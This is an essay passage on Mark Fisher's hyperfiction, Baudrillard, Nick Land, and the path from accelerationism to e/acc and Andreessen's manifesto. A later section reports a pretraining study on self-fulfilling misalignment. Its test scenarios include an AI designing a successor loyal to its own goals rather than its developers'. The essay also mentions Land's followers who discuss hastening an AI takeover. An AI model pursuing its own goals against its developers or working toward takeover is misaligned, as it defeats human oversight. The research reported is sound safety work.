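The last chapter, "Black Mirror", turns the disagreement into a distinction between two kinds of fiction. One is metafiction, which is fiction about its own making. Fisher's example is Samuel Beckett's *The Unnamable*, whose narrator suspects that someone else invented him as a character. That inventor must answer to a master, who answers to another master, and so on. Each step seems to offer a view from outside the story but only adds another level to it.

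Hyperfiction is Fisher's term for fiction that makes itself real. There must be feedback between the fiction and the world, and the fiction must remove any position above itself, such as that of an author in control. Fisher took the prefix from Baudrillard's "hyperreal" and says he is giving it a new use. The idea is very close to the CCRU's hyperstition, and Fisher, like Land, uses commercial hype to explain it.

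Fisher develops the idea through John Carpenter's horror film *In the Mouth of Madness* (1994). A publisher hires John Trent, an insurance investigator, to find Sutter Cane, its missing horror writer, whose books have sold more than a billion copies. Trent suspects a publicity stunt, but clues lead him to Hobb's End, a town that was supposed to exist only in Cane's novels. There Cane tells him that he is a character in the next one. Cane had believed he was inventing his monsters, but they were using him to write themselves into existence. Every new reader weakens the line between fantasy and reality and speeds up the monsters' return.

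Fisher values John Carpenter's *In the Mouth of Madness* because it doesn't mock horror from a distance. Its protagonist, Trent, mocks the genre, and the film's jokes are at his expense. But Fisher concedes that the film only depicts a feedback loop between fiction and reality. Viewers can't buy a Sutter Cane novel on leaving the cinema, whereas they could buy the toys after seeing Disney's *Toy Story*, and the film and the toys advertised each other. For this reason, Fisher calls Carpenter's film a parable and remarks that Disney's might be more terrifying.

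This reply to Baudrillard only partly succeeds. Fisher shows that a world produced from models doesn't have to be static, because feedback can amplify as well as stabilise. But he also needed to show that such loops can let in something new, and most of his evidence for this comes from inside novels and films. His examples from outside them include the word "cyberspace" and the *Necronomicon*, a book that the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft invented and that other people have since written about as if it existed. Both show a fiction spreading beyond its author's work, but neither shows it weakening the system Baudrillard described. *Toy Story*, which Fisher discusses at more length, is a merchandising campaign, in which a company creates a desire and sells the means of satisfying it. Baudrillard had already described this in his account of the code. Fisher could answer that evidence from fiction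 is good enough once theory and fiction have merged, but his concession about Carpenter's film depends on a distinction between the two.

### Hyperreality in *Capitalist Realism*

The phrase "capitalist realism", which made Fisher famous, appears in his 1999 thesis. Paraphrasing Baudrillard, he writes that psychology and psychoanalysis, as the "authorized forms of capitalist realism", put an end to the primitive double. Washington Socialist's *A Hyperrealist Afterlife in Mark Fisher's "Flatine Constructs"* notes that Fisher hadn't coined the term. He left it undefined in the thesis.

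*Capitalist Realism* (Fisher, 2009) defines its title concept as the widespread sense that capitalism is the only viable system and that nobody can even imagine a coherent alternative. Fisher thinks a slogan often credited to Fredric Jameson and Slavoj Žižek captures this exactly, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Jameson had argued that postmodern culture, with its pastiche and revivals, follows the logic of late capitalism, and Fisher says his concept could be included under Jameson's. He wanted a new name because conditions had worsened. When Jameson first wrote about postmodernism in the 1980s, the Soviet bloc still existed and British miners were still on strike. By 2009, a generation had grown up for whom the lack of an alternative was no longer an issue.

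Fisher's opening chapter doesn't mention Baudrillard, but one of its main ideas, "precorporation", closely resembles Baudrillard's code, which generates needs and opinions beforehand. Precorporation means that capitalist culture shapes desires and hopes in advance, so that it no longer has to absorb rebellion after the fact. Fisher's example is Kurt Cobain, the singer of Nirvana, who knew that "nothing runs better on MTV than a protest against MTV". Fisher explains Cobain's predicament by quoting Jameson. A footnote in Fisher's thesis, however, quotes Jameson crediting Baudrillard with the most dramatic account of how revolt becomes a working part of the system. Fisher therefore knew the idea from both writers, and by 2009 he was citing only Jameson for it.

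Fisher names Baudrillard later, in a chapter on bureaucracy and public relations. Fisher had taught in a further education college, and he describes inspections that graded teachers mainly on their paperwork. He also describes hospitals that performed many routine operations instead of a few urgent ones to meet their targets. He calls this "market Stalinism" because Stalin's officials had also valued the symbols of achievement above achievement itself.

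Fisher uses Žižek's version of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's "big Other" to explain why appearances matter so much. The big Other is the imaginary audience for whom a society keeps up its official story, even when no actual person believes it. One example is the British jeweller Gerald Ratner, who called his own products "crap" in an after-dinner speech. His customers may well have known the jewellery was poor, but once he had said so officially, his company lost £500 million in value and he lost his job.

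Fisher then says that much of Baudrillard's work was a commentary on this effect, in which people who stop believing in official fictions expect to reach plain reality but find it harder to locate. He returns to the opinion poll and adds the fly-on-the-wall documentary, where nobody can tell how the family would have behaved without the cameras. He argues that reality television later combined the two. On *Big Brother*, contestants are filmed constantly while viewers vote, and the votes change how the contestants behave. The slogan "You decide" sums up what Fisher, following Baudrillard, calls control by feedback. Viewers obey no one, because their own preferences direct the programme. Fisher thinks focus groups and surveys have brought the same feedback loop into education and government.

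Hyperreality helps to explain why people can't imagine an alternative. A system that runs on measured preferences has no dictator to oppose, and it can only offer people variations on what they have already chosen. Fisher doesn't make this last point explicitly, but it fits his complaint that the culture around him only rearranged its past. One objection is that surveys and votes sometimes record a wish for something different, and people who answer them can also organise outside them.

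Fisher puts Baudrillard's ideas into Žižek's framework, where they don't fit exactly. He writes of "the abolition of the Symbolic", but the Symbolic in Lacan is the shared order of language, law and official roles, while for Baudrillard the symbolic is the obligation to answer a gift. A judge's authority belongs to Lacan's Symbolic, but Baudrillard would see it as a power that doesn't let people give anything back. Fisher uses Baudrillard's account of polls and television but not his theory of the gift.

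Fisher dedicated *Capitalist Realism* in part to the readers of his blog, k-punk. Another blog, Torpedo the Ark, likens his remark that "Realism has nothing to do with the Real" to Baudrillard. However, the remark uses Lacan's vocabulary, so the likeness is not evidence that Fisher drew on Baudrillard.

Fisher had also changed his mind about feedback. In the thesis, he saw loops between fiction and reality as a way out of Baudrillard's melancholy. In 2009 he argued, much as Baudrillard had, that they keep people where they are. He still refused to treat this as final, and ended his discussion of the inspection regime by saying that only a new collective political subject could challenge such fatalism. Baudrillard had given up that hope by 1978.

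### The Goldsmiths event and "Terminator vs Avatar"

*Capitalist Realism* also argues against Land's picture of capital as a runaway machine intelligence. Fisher objects that no such "pure" capitalism can exist. Land expects capital to shed its human appearance, but Fisher thinks it depends on branding, advertising and a caring public image. Fisher could naturally have used Baudrillard against Land here, but he relies on Žižek and on Deleuze and Guattari, who held that capitalism always reimposes constraints after loosening them.

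In 2010 Goldsmiths, the London college where Fisher was a visiting fellow, hosted a symposium on accelerationism, and Fisher invited Noys, the movement's main critic. Fisher's contribution to the debate, "Terminator vs Avatar", argues that the left should reclaim acceleration from Land and turn it against capitalism. He draws chiefly on Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* and on Land's writing of the 1990s. He mentions Baudrillard only in passing, when he repeats a list of comparable books from Grant's introduction to Lyotard.

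The essay takes its title from two films by James Cameron. One of them, *Avatar*, celebrates a forest people untouched by industry, but it could only have been made with very advanced digital technology. Fisher concludes that hardly anyone really wants to return to life before capitalism, and he supports this with Lyotard's line that "there are no primitive societies". Lyotard wrote this in 1974 as a direct retort to Baudrillard.

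## How the lineage reaches techno-optimism and AI acceleration

Fisher wanted the left to take acceleration back from Land, but the people who revived the word in 2022 came from the technology industry. In May of that year a pseudonymous Twitter account, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that favours the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the announcement, in which Jezos called e/acc a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and calculation. Many of its members fear advanced AI. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account.

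### The argument from thermodynamics

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's reasoning. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to better absorb the energy flowing through it. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, living things do this well and do it faster as they multiply, so evolution is a special case of the principle. Intelligence speeds this up further by finding resources within a lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete inside a civilisation, and markets send resources to the useful ones. Jezos and bayeslord therefore call capitalism "a form of intelligence", which e/acc wants to help along.

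They base their case against regulation on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In their version, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness, so a regulator who makes companies more alike would slow adaptation. They add that officials work from crude models and incomplete information, and that a corrupt decision at the top spreads to everything below it.

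The physics supports much less than this. The fluctuation theorem they cite compares a process with the same process running backwards. In its simplest form, P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse. England used this to suggest how matter might get stuck in arrangements that absorb energy well. But the formula doesn't rank possible futures, and whether matter reaches an arrangement also depends on how easily it can get there. Forest fires, for example, turn free energy into entropy very quickly but don't become intelligent. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on this premise, calls it "memetically sticky" and places it at the core of e/acc.

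Ronald Fisher's theorem also covers only the change that natural selection produces among inherited differences in a constant environment, whereas new technologies change the environment companies compete in. Even if the universe did favour growth, that wouldn't make growth good. A commenter on the post made this point by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for younger organisms.

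In a footnote, Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that Land also emphasised capitalism as a form of intelligence in his "original founding text for accelerationism". It is unclear from the wording whether they got the idea from him. Their name for the end point of the process, the "technocapital singularity", is better evidence of his influence, because the phrase appears in the first sentence of Land's "Meltdown", though they may have picked it up second-hand.

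### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that technology and markets combine into "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". He also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

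The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" instead of notes. The list includes Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, but not Baudrillard, Deleuze, Guattari, Lyotard, Plant or Mark Fisher. The text comes closest to Baudrillard by accident, when Andreessen praises mass production by quoting Andy Warhol's remark that the President drinks the same Coke as everyone else. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death*, Baudrillard had used Warhol's repeated faces of Marilyn Monroe as a symbol of the death of the original.

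Land supplied the machine's name but little of Andreessen's argument. Andreessen takes his case against planning from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers, so no central office can gather it. The idea that advances in technology speed up further advances comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Andreessen bases his claim that everyone benefits on the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. According to an e-flux essay (2025) on an earlier round of accelerationist manifestos, the form "could leave a lot to the reader". Andreessen likewise does not explain what Land expected the machine to do.

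### From collapse to abundance

Andreessen keeps Land's idea of a process that drives itself. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates demand that companies meet by putting more people and machines to work. He wants to put intelligence and energy into a positive feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". He also treats this runaway market as self-correcting, and praises it for disciplining sellers who misjudge their customers. Land associated that kind of negative feedback with the family and the state.

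The case against resistance changed more. Baudrillard thought that opposition gave the system energy. Land opened his 2017 essay by predicting that readers would be "too slow to deal with it coherently". Beff Jezos and bayeslord think regulation does real damage, and Andreessen goes further, arguing that slowing AI causes deaths it could have prevented and that these are "a form of murder". Resistance can only do this much harm if it works. Andreessen complains that the United States never built the thousand nuclear plants President Nixon called for in 1973. Land described a machine that regulators could not stop, but campaigning for acceleration makes little sense unless people still have a choice about it.

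Baudrillard wanted the system to collapse, and Land welcomed the end of human control, but Andreessen promises cheap goods, rising wages and a population of 50 billion or more. He says of the techno-capital machine that "it serves us". In their 2022 version of e/acc, Beff Jezos and bayeslord take a position between Land's and Andreessen's. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and think that intelligence must move into other materials to spread to the stars. They also criticise transhumanism, which hopes to improve people through technology, as too centred on humans. Their e/acc kept Land's indifference to the human species in a more cheerful form, while Andreessen left it out.

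Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, answered criticism of e/acc by describing himself as a moderate Democrat and centrist who wanted "as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from the earlier accelerationist scene, treats this as an unwitting admission, since many in that scene had regarded e/acc from the start as "a centrist accelerationism".

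Land and Andreessen disagree most deeply about whether the process will continue to need people. Andreessen thinks it will, mainly because of comparative advantage. Even if a machine is better than people at everything, its time is limited, so it is more efficient to leave people the tasks where its lead is smallest. He concludes that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology. But comparative advantage shows only that people will have something to sell. If machines become cheap enough, the price of human work could fall below what a person needs to live on. Andreessen points to 300 years of rising wages, but throughout that time machines needed people to build and run them, and Land predicts that this will stop. Land supports his prediction mostly with analogies, so neither of them settles the question.

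Baudrillard wrote about artificial intelligence in short pieces, without developing a theory of it. In *Cool Memories*, his notebooks from the 1980s, he remarks that the sad thing about it is that "it lacks artifice and therefore intelligence". In "Xerox and Infinity", an essay in *The Transparency of Evil* (1990), he suggests that people dream of intelligent machines because they despair of their own intelligence or find it a burden. In his account, handing that intelligence over to machines frees people from responsibility for knowledge, much as leaving power to politicians frees them from wanting power. The remark about artifice has aged badly as a judgement of what machines can do. The point about responsibility is relevant to Andreessen, who concedes that machines take choices away from people but thinks abundance more than makes up for it, because Baudrillard suspected that people would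 be glad to lose those choices.

### Hyperstition and the training of AI models

Accelerationists can use hyperstition, the CCRU's term for fiction that makes itself true, because confident talk about a technology can attract the money and engineers it needs. Andreessen doesn't use the word, but he ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's claim that people have a "duty to be optimistic" because the future is open.

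In AI safety, "hyperstition" has come to refer to the worry that language models might imitate the AI systems described in their training text. A good deal of that text describes AI systems that deceive or attack their makers, and a model trained on it might behave the same way once someone tells it that it is an AI. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

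Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model (6.9 billion parameters), each on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained the baseline on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second version, they filtered out discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well.

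The researchers then put 4,174 questions to each model, every one describing a situation and offering a good and a bad course of action. One question, based on the AI-takeover scenario *AI 2027*, asks a model that is designing its successor whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

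| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models somewhat worse, since removing it lowered the rate of bad choices on both sets of questions. But adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by only six points, and not at all on the held-out questions. Adding good examples had a far larger effect, which lasted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline. The model trained on the extra bad stories also did better than the baseline, which we would not expect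 if such stories simply made models worse.

The models with good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues also note that their models are far behind the leading ones and that choosing between two written answers is a simple test. A model that picks the right answer on such a test might still act differently when given real tools and a long task.

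This is better evidence for hyperstition than anything the CCRU offered, because the researchers varied the stories and measured what changed. It doesn't support Land's idea of a future that guides its own arrival, since the model's imitation of its training text is enough to explain the result. The result does resemble Baudrillard's third order of simulacra, in which the copy comes first, but the researchers did not get the idea from him or from Land. They credit the alignment researcher Alex Turner. In their acknowledgements, they also thank Aaron Silverbook and a team called Hyperstition for hundreds of thousands of stories about aligned AI. The team took the CCRU's word for a project to make AI behave well, whereas the CCRU looked forward to machines escaping human control.

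### Land's reception in 2025 and 2026

After leaving Warwick, Land moved to Shanghai. In the 2010s he reappeared among the neoreactionaries, a group of bloggers hostile to democracy. By 2025 he was "suddenly everywhere", according to Spike Art Magazine. It lists long articles in *Compact* and the *Financial Times*, and a piece in *Tablet* that presented him as Silicon Valley's most important unknown name. That year the occult researcher Conrad Flynn talked about Land for much of an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. As d'Ancona reports, Flynn called Land "huge in Silicon Valley" and said Land believes that AI developers are building the demons of the Book of Revelation.

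Such coverage is weak evidence of how much influence Land has. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* introduces him as an almost mythic figure in Silicon Valley and cites Andreessen's list of patron saints as support. The list is real evidence, but more profiles citing it don't add to that evidence. Flynn's account has a different weakness. The CCRU deliberately mixed invented demons with genuine scholarship, so a reader who thinks Land literally believes in the demons may be mistaking theory-fiction for doctrine.

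Land has expressed support for e/acc, but his outlook remains much darker than Andreessen's. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) reports that he expects digital superintelligence to kill everyone, and that followers in San Francisco ask whether to bring about an AI takeover as fast as possible. His expectation is close to what he wrote in the 1990s. His politics have changed much more. He was once a socialist, but d'Ancona quotes him saying that he and the Russian nationalist thinker Alexander Dugin share a contempt for modern liberalism, "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster".

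### Ideas and interests in Silicon Valley

Some critics think this ancestry explains a good deal about Silicon Valley's politics. According to Guerrero (2026), in *“The Nerd Reich” is the book Silicon Valley elites don’t want...*, the journalist Gil Durán's book *The Nerd Reich* traces a line from obscure philosophers and "anti-human subcultures" to the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Donald Trump and JD Vance. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counts 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and reads it as the creed of a religion of progress. But he focuses on a different ancestor, Hayek, who is an awkward choice because he had attacked an earlier "religion of the engineers" among the followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon.

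Other critics focus first on who profits. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, by the technology writer Molly White, describes both effective altruism and e/acc as "a thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. The day after Andreessen published his manifesto, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that early AI investors like him stood to gain most from what he was promoting. The article treats "techno-capital machine" as Andreessen's own term and leaves Land out, which doesn't weaken its criticism. An article in Mother Jones names Land first among e/acc's forerunners but calls the movement intellectually hollow, and suggests that it attracts people because it requires nothing particular of them.

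Family trees of this kind can also group together people who disagree, making them seem to share a single ideology. The philosopher Émile Torres derives e/acc partly from transhumanism and effective altruism, yet Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote their notes partly against both. Andreessen's saints include Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who supported Mussolini. The word "accelerationism" is also misleading, because white supremacists use it for a strategy of provoking race war through terrorism.

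In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) tries to connect ideology with economic power. He observes that critics of "technofascism" tend to focus on technology billionaires' extreme views. Toscano himself asks whether a new pattern of capitalist power is forming around the largest technology companies, and he links it to the building of data centres.

The economic explanation seems stronger for Andreessen. An investor in AI has reason to oppose regulation whether or not he has read Land, and the manifesto takes much of its argument from Hayek but only a phrase from Land. Financial interest explains less about Beff Jezos and bayeslord's post-humanism, or about the followers who want a takeover to come sooner, because investors don't need the human species to be replaced. If Land's ideas have changed what people in Silicon Valley want, the evidence is more likely to come from this group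 than from Andreessen.
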